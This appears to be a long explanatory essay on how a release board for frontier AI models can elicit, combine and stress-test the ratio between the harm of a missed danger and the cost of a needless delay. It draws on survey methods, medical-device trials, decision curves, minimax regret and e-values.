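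Some people can't name a probability but can say what they would do at a given one. A multiple price list is an ordered series of such choices, used to find the point where the person switches. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) suggests that AI assistants could use these lists to learn how much risk a user will take, such as the risk of missing a flight in return for a shorter journey. Someone who would release a model at a 0.3% chance of danger but hold it back at 1% has an *L* between 99 and 332.

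In swing weighting, the respondent imagines that every loss has happened, gives 100 points to the one they would most like to undo, and scores the others in proportion. In the table's example, undoing the deaths from an attack gets 100 points, undoing its economic damage gets 20, restoring three months of benefits to users gets 3, and restoring the developer's lead gets 1. The scores show how much each loss contributes to the ratio, but the method assumes that the losses add up. Large ratios are also hard to elicit this way, because many people won't give anything less than 1 point. Respondents can avoid this problem by scoring the delay against a medium-sized harm, and then that harm against the attack.

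In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several ways, and researchers estimate from the choices how much each feature mattered, without asking anyone for a ratio. Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, gave 250 women in England and Wales 12 choices, each between two hypothetical tests and no screening. The tests differed in deaths, false positives, missed cancers and unnecessary treatment. On average, the women would accept 205 false positives, or 2.59 missed cancers, to avoid one death.

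One missed cancer was therefore about as bad as 79 false positives. The survey counted deaths separately, so this figure excludes the deaths that missed cancers cause. If earlier diagnosis would have prevented a death in half of the missed cancers, *L* would be about 180. An AI survey that listed deaths and missed dangers as separate features would need the same correction.

Someone who would accept a 1% chance of a cyberattack, or a 1% chance of a biological attack, might not accept both risks together. *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* addresses this problem using 419 sets of choices about heart failure devices that could cause both death and serious bleeding.

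Willingness to pay expresses both losses in money. In the table's example, a household that would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack values avoiding the attack at $50,000, which is 500 times the $100 it would pay to avoid the delay. Richer households can pay more to avoid either loss, so the effect of wealth partly cancels out in the ratio. Economists sometimes calculate willingness to pay without asking anyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that people in its model would give up at least 70% of their yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That result depends on the preferences the model assumes, so it isn't evidence of what real people would pay.

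### Patients' preferences and trial error rates

Medical researchers have used patients' survey answers to set a standard of evidence. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) uses a discrete-choice survey in which heart failure patients weighed longer life and better physical function against the risks of an implanted device. From their answers, it estimates a patient's losses from a false approval and from a false rejection. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best false-approval rate was 3.2%, slightly looser than the usual 2.5%. The best rate could fall below 2.5% for cautious patients or riskier devices.

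The trial would have an 83.2% chance of detecting an effective device. If the device has a 50% chance of working and only one possible size of benefit, these figures imply that a false approval is about 3.5 times as bad as a false rejection. The usual 2.5% rate would imply a ratio of 4.7. According to *On the effect of flexible adjustment of the p value significance threshold*, most clinical trials assume a ratio of 4, so asking patients changed the standard only slightly in this trial.

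It made much more difference in Parkinson's disease. In *Use of Bayesian decision analysis to maximize value*, Chaudhuri, Ben Chaouch and colleagues considered devices for patients who had already received deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes, and for patients who had not. The best false-approval rate was between 4.0% and 10.0% for the experienced patients and between 0.2% and 4.4% for the others. In both groups, this rate rose with symptom severity.

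Clinical Leader (2018) describes a Parkinson's survey with 2,752 completed responses, enough to calculate separate rates for people with different attitudes to risk. *Parkinson's patients' tolerance for risk and willingness to wait* (2021) examined the largest risks patients would accept and how long they would wait for a new device. AI surveys would need both kinds of question because waiting is the main loss from a false alarm.

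Few manufacturers have adopted the method. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* (Rincon-Gonzalez, Selig and colleagues, 2022) reviews five case studies and attributes this partly to a shortage of good preference data. *Use of Bayesian decision analysis in the design of patient-centered clinical trials* (Ben Chaouch, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers have since extended the method to kidney failure devices.

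### Surveys about AI risk

No published study appears to have elicited a loss ratio for releasing a frontier AI model. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) comes closest. It reports a survey of 933 Australians in which 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Since this removes 4.5 percentage points of risk, the delay is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is at least 22 times as bad as ten years of waiting. If the loss from waiting is proportional to its length, a catastrophe must be at least 890 times as bad as a three-month delay.

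Half of the respondents would also refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. For them, *L* is above 99 even when a false alarm means losing both benefits. Under Bostrom's life-expectancy formula, a 33% risk would be acceptable for 20 extra years of life alone. The respondents may have been thinking of future generations, doubting the promised benefits, or simply reacting to the word "catastrophic".

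Most other polls show only the direction of people's views. The AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) doesn't measure how much that 64% would give up to slow it down. Even people who strongly fear AI may not be willing to give up anything to reduce the risk. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

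Expert surveys tend to measure how likely experts think harm is, which helps to estimate *p* but not *L*. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from 24 risks would be over five years. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks above 10%, even if companies and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Someone who agrees with that estimate still needs to know what chance would be acceptable.

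### Distorted answers

People often give much the same answer whether an attack would kill a thousand people or a hundred thousand. If every death counts equally, *L* should be about a hundred times higher for the larger attack. A survey can detect this by giving different death tolls to different groups. If the average ratio hardly changes, it reflects a general fear of attacks and can't be used to set a threshold for a particular one. People may also fail to distinguish between long delays, since a majority of the Australians would accept even a 50-year delay.

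The elicitation method can change the ratio by a factor of ten or more. In a comparison by Hall and colleagues, a discrete-choice survey found that women would accept 47.8 false positives from breast screening to avoid one death, while direct questions gave 500 to 10,000. When a survey asks whether people would accept a fixed trade-off, the ratio it offers can also be mistaken for the most they would accept. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a survey of 1,018 women in which over 60% would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. That is about seven false positives per cancer detected, but these women might have accepted many more.

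The wording of a question also affects the answers. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters several differently worded questions about overseeing advanced AI. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority*, found that support ranged from 59% to 78%. A majority supported oversight under every wording, so a poll like this can settle whether people want it. A shift of that size would be harder to ignore when eliciting a loss ratio, because the answer is a number.

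Very small probabilities cause the most trouble, because someone who means 0.01% but says 0.1% lowers *L* from 9,999 to 999. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) measured people's estimates of extinction risk with a slider that moved in steps of 1%. That slider would be too coarse for an indifference probability, since the smallest answer above zero gives an *L* of 99 and zero makes it infinite. Offering choices such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 is better. Hall and colleagues tested four ways of displaying small risks with 50 women and chose a branching diagram that most of the women preferred.

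Answers about probability also vary with the audience and the format. People at a Harvard event put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similar disaster at around 50%, while AI researchers answering a similar question gave a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the self-selected audience, different wording, and the use of ranges instead of exact numbers.

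### A protocol for a release board

A board can catch many of these errors by asking each member for the ratio in two ways and discussing any differences between the answers. Members assessing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, should choose the ratio before they see the test results, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the decision they want.

The board first writes down what each error means. A false alarm is a three-month delay of a safe model, during which customers keep the existing one. A missed danger is a release that leads to an attack killing 10,000 people, which would not otherwise have happened. The members want the ratio to reflect losses to society, so they leave out the company's legal costs and publicity.

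Each member then privately answers the direct question and fills in a price list. The list gives six chances of danger, from 0.03% to 10%, and the member marks each "release" or "hold back". All the answers below are invented.

| Member | Needless delays accepted | Switches to holding back between | *L* from the list | Revised *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.03% and 0.1% | 999 to 3,332 | 100 to 300 |
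| B | 20 | 3% and 10% | 9 to 32 | 10 to 30 |
| C | 500 | 0.1% and 0.3% | 332 to 999 | 300 to 1,000 |
| D | 200 | 0.3% and 1% | 99 to 332 | 100 to 300 |
| E | Gives no number | Holds back at every level | Above 3,332 | Refuses |

A's two answers contradict each other. An *L* of 50 means releasing a model with a 1% chance of causing the attack. Holding back a model with a 0.1% chance means accepting about 1,000 needless delays, or 250 years of waiting, to avoid one attack. After seeing both consequences, A finds the first too reckless and the second too cautious, and settles on an *L* of 100 to 300.

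The board can check these figures by converting them to dollars. At $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion, which gives an *L* of 20 if a delay costs $5 billion. A's range implies that the attack would cost $500 billion to $1.5 trillion, so A should explain what makes up the amount above $100 billion, perhaps economic damage and the risk of further attacks. B should explain why those things add so little.

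The members answer again for an attack that kills 100,000 people. If D's ratio rises only from 200 to 220, D probably wasn't paying attention to the number of deaths. After discussing their reasons, the members give their final ranges in private so that junior members don't copy senior ones.

The middle member's range is 100 to 300, which gives a threshold between 0.3% and 1%. The board should record that range, the more extreme answers, and the reasons for each. It can then check whether its decision would change within that range.

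### People who refuse the trade

The board should treat E's refusal as a position, not a missing answer. Kaivanto calls the values behind such refusals protected values, because the people who hold them won't trade them for any amount of something else. Some advocates of innovation hold the opposite position, that speculative harms should never delay AI's benefits. Refusal doesn't necessarily mean that someone misunderstood the question. The researchers were surprised that many of the patients with multiple system atrophy would accept no extra risk for a cure, despite their poor quality of life.

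E might raise Haggstrom's objection that the people at risk haven't consented. The usual reply is that the board can't avoid the trade-off, since releasing and delaying both have consequences. E can answer that being forced to choose doesn't make the trade-off acceptable. This is fair, but it doesn't help the board when both choices could kill people.

The board can also lower the probability and ask again. If E would release a model with a one in a billion chance of causing the attack, E's *L* is very high but finite. If E still refuses, E objects to imposing the risk at all, and no ratio will represent that objection. The board could instead adopt a fixed limit on the risk to any one person, like HSE's upper limit for nuclear plants.

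Polls often fail to separate refusal from a demand for strong evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, reports that a majority of Americans thought expert-level AI should be developed either never or only once people had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. That majority combines people who reject the trade entirely with people who would accept it once AI is safe and may therefore have a finite *L*.

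Leaving out people who refuse to give a ratio can change the result. Suppose seven people give ratios of 20, 50, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, and three others refuse to accept any danger. The median of the seven ratios is 100. If the refusals count as higher than any number, the median of all ten answers is between 200 and 500. A refusal to accept any delay should instead count as lower than any number.

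### Whose ratio should count

A patient who chooses an implant receives the benefit and takes the risk. With AI, customers and shareholders lose most from a delay, but a missed danger could kill people who have never used the model. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged users and other affected people most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them.

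Developers' own losses are a poor guide to *L* because other people bear most of the harm, and only 23% of the Australians surveyed trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Users know what they would lose from a delay, but a survey of a company's customers would probably give too low an *L* if AI resembles deep brain stimulation, where existing users accept more risk than non-users.

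Rincon-Gonzalez and colleagues advise sampling the people who would use a medical device. For AI, the sample should also include people who would not use the model but would be exposed to its harm. Each group knows more about its own loss, so it makes sense to rely more on users' answers about the loss from a delay and more on the exposed public's answers about the loss from a missed danger.

Koessler and colleagues would leave the final choice to regulators, and mention public consultations as a way to involve other people. Companies could also hold consultations, but in its review of one developer, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators about its risk tolerance.

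### Combining the answers

People who agree on whom to ask may still disagree on how to combine the answers. Suppose *L* is 5 for developers, 50 for users and 5,000 for the exposed public, and each group has equal weight.

| Method | Combined *L* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average the thresholds | 15 | 6.2% |
| Take the median | 50 | 2.0% |
| Multiply the ratios and take the cube root | 108 | 0.9% |
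| Average the ratios | 1,685 | 0.06% |

All four methods use the same answers, but the highest threshold they produce is about a hundred times the lowest. Averaging the ratios gives most of the influence to whoever names the largest ratio, while averaging the thresholds gives it to whoever names the smallest. Exaggerating in either direction has little effect on the median. If everyone prefers ratios closer to their own, the median would also beat any other ratio in a majority vote.

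None of these methods takes account of how much each person stands to lose. Suppose Ann loses 1 unit from a delay and 5 from a missed danger, while Bob loses 0.01 and 50. Their ratios are 5 and 5,000, which average about 2,500. But together they lose 55 from a missed danger and 1.01 from a delay, a ratio of about 54. Adding up the losses before dividing is the right method for minimizing total expected loss. It requires a common unit, though, and if that unit is money, rich people's losses will count for more.

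A single figure can also hide differences between groups of people. *Using a patient-centred composite endpoint in a secondary analysis* combined the results of a trial on high blood pressure in pregnancy with women's views about the possible outcomes. Almost two-thirds of the women gave the harms equal weight, about a quarter were most concerned about very early birth, and a small minority mainly wanted to take less medication. Tight control of blood pressure suited about 85% of the women, and doctors could treat the rest differently.

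A developer can't release a model for some people and protect everyone else from its effects. The people who lose the vote may therefore also face the most danger. Koessler and colleagues point out that US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI regulator could similarly use the median ratio for most releases and a higher one when most of the harm would fall on a vulnerable group.

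## Testing how far a decision depends on the ratio

A board that has narrowed *L* to between 100 and 300 may not need to narrow it further. Every ratio in that range favours holding back a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous and releasing one with a 0.1% chance. The board needs a more exact figure only if the chance of danger is between about 0.3% and 1%.

### The effect of an error in *L*

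How much an error in *L* matters depends on which standard the board is setting. The table shows three standards that depend on the ratio. It assumes even prior odds for the last three columns and a harm rate of 1 in 100 for the prompts. It also uses the earlier example, in which safe models average 40 on a test and dangerous ones 60, with a standard deviation of 10.

| *L* | Probability threshold | Clean prompts needed | Cutoff score | Safe models above the cutoff |
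|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 458 | 38 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 915 | 27 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,372 | 15 | 99% |

Multiplying *L* by ten divides the probability threshold by about ten but adds only about 457 prompts to the test. Raising *L* from 100 to 1,000 lengthens the test by half, and a developer that runs 1,372 prompts has covered every ratio up to 1,000.

The cutoff score falls by ln 10 (about 2.3) divided by the separation between the two distributions, where the cutoff and the separation are both in standard deviations. The separation here is 2, so the cutoff falls by 1.15 standard deviations, or 11.5 points. Kaivanto points out that each extra dollar of loss moves the cutoff less than the one before. Raising the estimated loss from $1 trillion to $2 trillion moves it only as far as raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion.

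A small change in the cutoff can still affect many models, as the last column shows. With the better test described earlier, whose averages are 30 and 70, raising *L* from 10 to 100 increases the share of safe models held back only from 8% to 20%. Improving the test is therefore one way to make disagreement about *L* matter less.

The expected loss from a mistake is a better guide to how carefully *L* should be estimated. If the true ratio is 100 and the board uses 10, it will wrongly release models with a chance of danger between 1% and 9.1%. At the top of that range, releasing a model adds an expected loss equal to about eight needless delays, compared with holding it back. If the board uses 1,000 instead, it will wrongly hold back models between 0.1% and 1%, and the added expected loss is at most 0.9 of a needless delay. For a single decision, underestimating *L* tenfold can therefore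 add about nine times as much expected loss as overestimating it tenfold. But if nearly all of a developer's models fall between 0.1% and 1%, overestimating *L* would lead to wrong decisions much more often than underestimating it.

### Refining *L* or the probability first

Each cell in the next table gives the expected loss from release divided by the expected loss from delay, for a given *L* and chance of danger. Release is better when this number is below 1, and delay is better when it is above 1.

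| *L* | 0.01% chance | 0.1% chance | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Release (0.001) | Release (0.01) | Release (0.1) | Neither settled (1.1) |
| 100 | Release (0.01) | Release (0.1) | Neither settled (1.0) | Delay (11) |
| 1,000 | Release (0.1) | Neither settled (1.0) | Delay (10) | Delay (111) |
| 10,000 | Neither settled (1.0) | Delay (10) | Delay (101) | Delay (1,111) |

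The cells marked "release" or "delay" stay the same even if *L* and the odds of danger are both wrong by a factor of three in the same direction. On the diagonal, a slight change in either can reverse the decision. If the developer has good safeguards, gating will be the best choice in many of these cells.

A board can use its own ranges to decide which number to estimate more precisely first. Suppose it puts *L* between 100 and 300, which places the threshold between 0.33% and 0.99%, and puts the chance of danger between 0.1% and 3%. Even if the board learned *L* exactly, the decision would remain open because the threshold would still fall inside the range for the chance of danger. Learning the chance of danger exactly would settle the decision unless it fell between 0.33% and 0.99%. If the chance of danger is equally likely to fall within each doubling in its range, it would land there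 about a third of the time, so the board should estimate it first.

The advice reverses if the testers are confident that the chance of danger is between 0.3% and 0.5% but board members' ratios run from 20 to 1,000. In that case, an afternoon spent discussing *L* could achieve more than another month of testing. The same may be true for very rare harms, because more clean test results would barely change the probability.

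### Break-even ratios and one-sided bounds

Break-even analysis finds the value of *L* at which the decision flips, which is the implied ratio from before, (1 − *p*)/*p*. At a 0.5% chance of danger, this ratio is 199, so the board only has to judge whether a missed danger is more or less than 199 times as bad as a needless delay. If the delay costs $5 billion, the board has to judge whether the harm would exceed $995 billion.

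US agencies use break-even analysis when they can't price everything a rule would achieve. They calculate how much the unpriced benefits would have to be worth for the rule to pay for itself. When the Department of Transportation required better rear visibility in cars, for example, it relied partly on benefits it had not priced, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own children. RAND took this approach to AI in an October 2025 report on what must be true for the benefits of measures against AI risks to justify their costs.

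Jones suggests in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that spending 5% of GDP a year on catastrophic risks could be justified if the danger lies within the next two decades. Twenty years at that rate comes to about one year's GDP, or $85,000 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending breaks even if it reduces each person's risk of death by 0.85 percentage points. Skeptics can then debate whether safety research could achieve that reduction, a narrower question than how much society should care about AI risk.

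A board can often defend only a lower limit on the harm and an upper limit on the cost of delay. Dividing the first by the second gives the lowest defensible *L*. If an attack would kill at least 10,000 people and each life is valued at $10 million, the harm is at least $100 billion. If a delay would cost at most $8 billion, *L* is at least 12.5 and the threshold is at most 7.4%. The board should therefore hold back a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, even if the harm estimate leaves out most of the harm.

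At a 2% chance of danger, these limits don't settle the decision. The break-even ratio is 49, so the harm would have to exceed $392 billion to justify a delay that costs $8 billion. The members can ask whether economic damage, injuries and further attacks could plausibly add $292 billion to the deaths they have already counted.

Justifying release requires the opposite bounds from justifying delay, an upper bound on the harm from release and a lower bound on the loss from delay. An upper bound on the harm from a general-purpose model is hard to defend, so one-sided bounds will support delay more often than release. Failing to justify delay with one-sided bounds does not show that release is right.

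### Decision curves

A developer that will use the same safety test on many models needs to know which test suits its loss ratio. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way to compare medical tests when doctors and patients disagree about how bad it is to miss a disease. It calculates each test's net benefit across a range of thresholds. For AI models, the formula is:

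net benefit = (share of dangerous models flagged × base rate) − (share of safe models flagged × (1 − base rate) × *w*)

The base rate is the share of all models that are dangerous, and *w* is the odds at the threshold, which equal 1/*L*. The formula subtracts the false alarms, weighted by how bad they are, from the dangerous models caught. If *L* is 49, for instance, 49 false alarms cancel out one dangerous model caught.

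*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates the method with an invented study of men who may need a prostate biopsy. One in ten has a dangerous cancer. A statistical model gives a higher net benefit than either a simpler test or a biopsy for everyone, except at thresholds below 2% or 3%. Because biopsies are painful and can cause serious infections, the researchers consider such low thresholds hard to justify. Doctors can therefore agree to use the model even if one has a threshold of 5% and another 15%.

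The next example compares two invented AI safety tests, assuming 10% of models are dangerous. Test A flags 95% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, while test B flags 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. The table gives the net benefit per 100 models. Releasing every model always has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold | *L* | Test A | Test B | Hold back every model | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
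| 20% | 4 | 0.5 | 4.9 | −12.5 | Test B |
| 10% | 9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 | A or B |
| 5% | 19 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 5.3 | Test A |
| 2% | 49 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 8.2 | Test A |
| 1% | 99 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 9.1 | Test A, narrowly |
| 0.5% | 199 | 9.3 | 6.0 | 9.5 | Hold back every model |

Test A is best when *L* is between 9 and about 108. A board whose members' estimates of *L* range from 20 to 100 can therefore adopt it without agreeing on a value. Above about 108, even a model that passes is too dangerous to deploy, so the test is useless to the developer. Accuracy would be a poor basis for choosing between the tests, because it would favor test B, which classifies 91.5% of models correctly, over test A, which classifies only 63.5% correctly, even where test A is the better choice.

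The burden of running a test also counts against it. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtracting one divided by that number from the net benefit. If the answer for AI models is 1,000, each test's net benefit falls by 0.1 per 100 models. At a threshold of 1%, this makes holding back every model slightly better than using test A.

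The curves account for disagreement about *L* but not for errors in the other inputs. If only 1% of models are dangerous, test A becomes better than test B at an *L* of 99 instead of 9. Developers may also know of too few dangerous models to estimate the 95% and 60% figures reliably.

A 2023 paper on confidence intervals, also called *Decision curve analysis*, explains that the method uses the threshold twice, to decide which cases to flag and to weigh the false alarms. This raises a further problem with probability estimates, which can rank every case correctly and still be harmful if they are all too low. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every predicted risk by ten, so that a doctor tells a patient with a 40% risk that it is 4%. An AI testing team that made the same mistake would still rank its models correctly, but under a 1% threshold it would release a model with a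 5% chance of danger because it would estimate that chance at 0.5%.

### Worst cases and regret

Sometimes a developer can defend only a range for the chance of danger and has no good reason to favour any figure within it. Wald's worst-case rule and minimax regret both avoid the need to choose one. Wald's rule picks the option with the lowest maximum loss. Minimax regret picks the option with the lowest maximum regret, where regret is how much more an option loses than the best choice would have lost. The economist Charles Manski sets out both rules in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

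The worst-case rule and minimax regret can lead to different decisions. Suppose the chance of danger is between 0.1% and 1.5%, a missed danger costs $500 billion and a needless delay costs $5 billion. The expected loss is up to $7.5 billion for release and up to $5 billion for delay, so the worst-case rule favours delay. Minimax regret favours release, because releasing loses at most $2.6 billion more than delaying (if the chance is 1.5%), while delaying can lose $4.5 billion more than releasing (if the chance is 0.1%).

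| Loss from a needless delay | *L* | Highest regret from release | Highest regret from delay | Lower regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 100 | $2.6 billion | $4.5 billion | Release |
| $2 billion | 250 | $5.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Delay |

Changing the assumed loss from delay reverses the result, so a board can't use minimax regret to avoid estimating the losses. Minimax regret doesn't entirely avoid probabilities either. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows that, in a choice between a policy with a known value and one with an uncertain value, it gives the same answer as assuming the midpoint of the range. The midpoint here is 0.8%, which is below the threshold for an *L* of 100 and above the one for 250. With an *L* of 100, anyone who persuades the board to raise the upper end of the range from 1.5% to 3% can therefore turn a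 release into a delay.

Even so, minimax regret has a large advantage over the worst-case rule. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that the worst-case rule typically preserves the status quo whatever the data show. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) says that in medicine, following the worst-case rule means ignoring trial results, while following minimax regret does not. A board that followed the worst-case rule could also ignore safety tests, since no clean result completely excludes a catastrophe.

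The worst-case rule can also give too much weight to disasters that the decision would hardly affect. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) makes this point about infrastructure planning, where minimax regret is popular under the name "least worst regret". If a rival would cause the same catastrophe whatever the developer does, the developer's regret is small even though the loss is enormous.

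A common objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose release costs nothing if a model is safe and $9 billion if it is dangerous, while delay costs $5 billion either way. The highest regret is $4 billion for release and $5 billion for delay, so the developer should release. Now add a third option, cancelling the project, which costs $100 billion if the model is safe and $1 billion if it is dangerous. Cancelling has by far the highest regret, but it raises the regret from releasing a dangerous model to $8 billion, so the developer should now delay. *Econometrics For Decision Making* replies that this inconsistency matters only to the extent that it harms welfare, and that when minimax regret recommends a single option, no other option clearly beats it. This defence is reasonable, but a board should still fix its list of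 options before calculating regret.

Manski notes that minimax regret can also favour dividing people between two treatments. For the $5 billion delay, that would mean giving 64% of users the model and making the rest wait. For a $2 billion delay, the share given the model falls to 21%. This calculation is valid only if harm is proportional to the number of users. One attacker with access can cause the whole disaster, so releasing the model to a fifth of users may carry much more than a fifth of the risk.

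Collecting more evidence is another way to limit regret. In *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026), the regret from a wrong decision equals the size of the effect at stake, and gathering more data has a fixed cost. If a $1 billion study would reveal the true chance of danger, paying for it limits the developer's regret to $1 billion, compared with $2.6 billion for releasing immediately.

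In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) applies minimax regret to how a developer should divide its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers before anyone knows how well safety research works. A regulator limits how much service customers may lose. Committing early to fixed shares loses little in the cases Gan tested, unless safety work also advances capabilities.

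The choice also depends surprisingly little on the initial danger. If customers may lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period of rapid AI progress, one good plan is to take computing power from them for safety research, mostly early on. That plan comes within one percentage point of the lowest risk Gan found, whether the risk at full speed is 75% or 25%. The limit on lost services matters more. At 11.5%, customers can be the better source of extra computing power, but at 34.5% capability research always is. The limit partly acts as a loss ratio because it determines how much people must give up for safety.

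All these rules require a list of possible outcomes. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes them as choices among "known unknowns", so they leave out any danger nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues mention a related method, robust decision making, in which planners test each option against many possible futures and several measures of success. Planners use it for climate and disaster risks, but its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

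### Linked uncertainties and very large losses

*L* and the chance of danger may rise together, but the two-way table treats them as independent. A more capable model may be more likely to enable an attack, and the attack may be worse. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, the chance of danger is 0.2% and the harm would be $100 billion. In the second, the chance is 1.8% and the harm would be $900 billion. The averages are 1% and $500 billion, which would make release and a delay that costs $5 billion almost equally good. But the expected harm is $8.2 billion, because the larger harm is also the more likely one, so the developer should delay.

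If the pairs were reversed, with the $900 billion harm at 0.2% and the $100 billion harm at 1.8%, the averages would be the same but the expected harm would be only $1.8 billion, so the developer should release. A board therefore needs to estimate probability and harm together for each case, multiply them, and then average the results.

Very large disasters cause a different problem, because it is hard to estimate the average loss from a typical disaster. Suppose the smallest attack does $20 billion of harm, and the probability that an attack does more than *x* billion dollars of harm is (20/*x*)^α. A lower α means a fatter tail, so rare, enormous attacks account for more of the expected loss. The table again assumes that a delay costs $5 billion.

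| α | Median harm | Average harm | *L* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $32 billion | $60 billion | 12 | 7.7% |
| 1.1 | $38 billion | $220 billion | 44 | 2.2% |
| 1.05 | $39 billion | $420 billion | 84 | 1.2% |

The median attack hardly changes, but *L* increases sevenfold. Even a record of 20 past attacks would leave a standard error of roughly 0.3 in α, which is too large to tell the rows apart reliably. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless the board assumes a maximum possible harm, which can then largely determine *L*. For example, with an α of 0.5, raising the maximum a hundredfold raises *L* tenfold.

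Fat tails are a reason to use the average harm instead of the median, but they also give a single frightening scenario great influence. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses what happens if a regulator greatly overestimates the probability or severity of a "red line event", one whose expected loss alone would make the regulator ban or delay AI. A board can check for this error by calculating the scenario's break-even probability. A $50 trillion catastrophe alone is enough to justify a delay costing $5 billion if its probability is above 1 in 10,000. If the members can't defend a figure that high, they should consider whether the other harms justify the delay.

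### Choosing *L* after seeing the result

Suppose a board sets *L* at 100 before the tests, which makes the threshold 1%. If the results leave a 1.5% chance that the model is dangerous, it fails. If an executive then persuades the board that a missed danger is only 60 times as bad as a delay, the threshold rises to 1.6% and the model passes. Both ratios might be reasonable. But a board that prefers to release, and can pick any ratio between 50 and 200 after seeing the result, is in effect always using 50.

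Choosing the stakes after seeing the result also breaks the guarantees of ordinary significance tests. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) gives a vaccination example that also applies to AI releases. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model to testers does 20 units of harm, releasing it to customers does 100, and publishing it for everyone does 500. The developer wants to keep the expected harm from a dangerous model to at most 1 unit. The p-value is the probability that a dangerous model would do at least this well on the test. The expected harm can exceed the limit if the developer follows a rule that seems natural, which is to choose the widest release for which the p-value multiplied by the harm is at most 1. This rule allows release to testers at a p-value of 0.05 or below, to customers at 0.01 or below, and to everyone at 0.002 or below.

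A dangerous model would then reach only testers 4% of the time, customers 0.8% of the time and everyone 0.2% of the time. The expected harm is 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.6 units, well above the limit. Each kind of release would meet the limit if it were the only one available, but the expected harm exceeds it because the developer uses the result to choose among them. The same thing can happen when managers wait to see strong results before deciding what kind of release to propose.

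Grünwald solves this by replacing the p-value with an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the model is dangerous. One example is 1 divided by the likelihood ratio. The developer may choose any release whose harm is at most the e-value times the limit. Because of the bound on the e-value's average, a dangerous model's expected harm stays within the limit however the developer arrived at its options. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, proves that when people choose the significance level after seeing the data, a p-value keeps this kind of guarantee only if 1 divided by the p-value is an e-value.

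In the example, publishing the model for everyone requires an e-value of 500. If the harm rate is 1 in 100 and a safe model fails half as often, reaching that value takes 1,234 clean prompts. The e-value requirement protects the developer from an honest change of plan, but an executive who wants to publish the model can still dishonestly claim that doing so would cause 100 units of harm instead of 500.

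*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that developers register their decision criteria before deciding on release, and publish the loss ratio and prior odds behind their standard of evidence. Developers should still be able to change the ratio after registering it. In Grünwald's vaccine example, a virus spreads faster than expected during a trial, which is a good reason to consider vaccinating more people. A developer might similarly learn that a rival has released a comparable model, or that hospitals urgently need the one it is testing. It should then record the old and new ratios and the event that justified the change, and report what it would have decided under each ratio.
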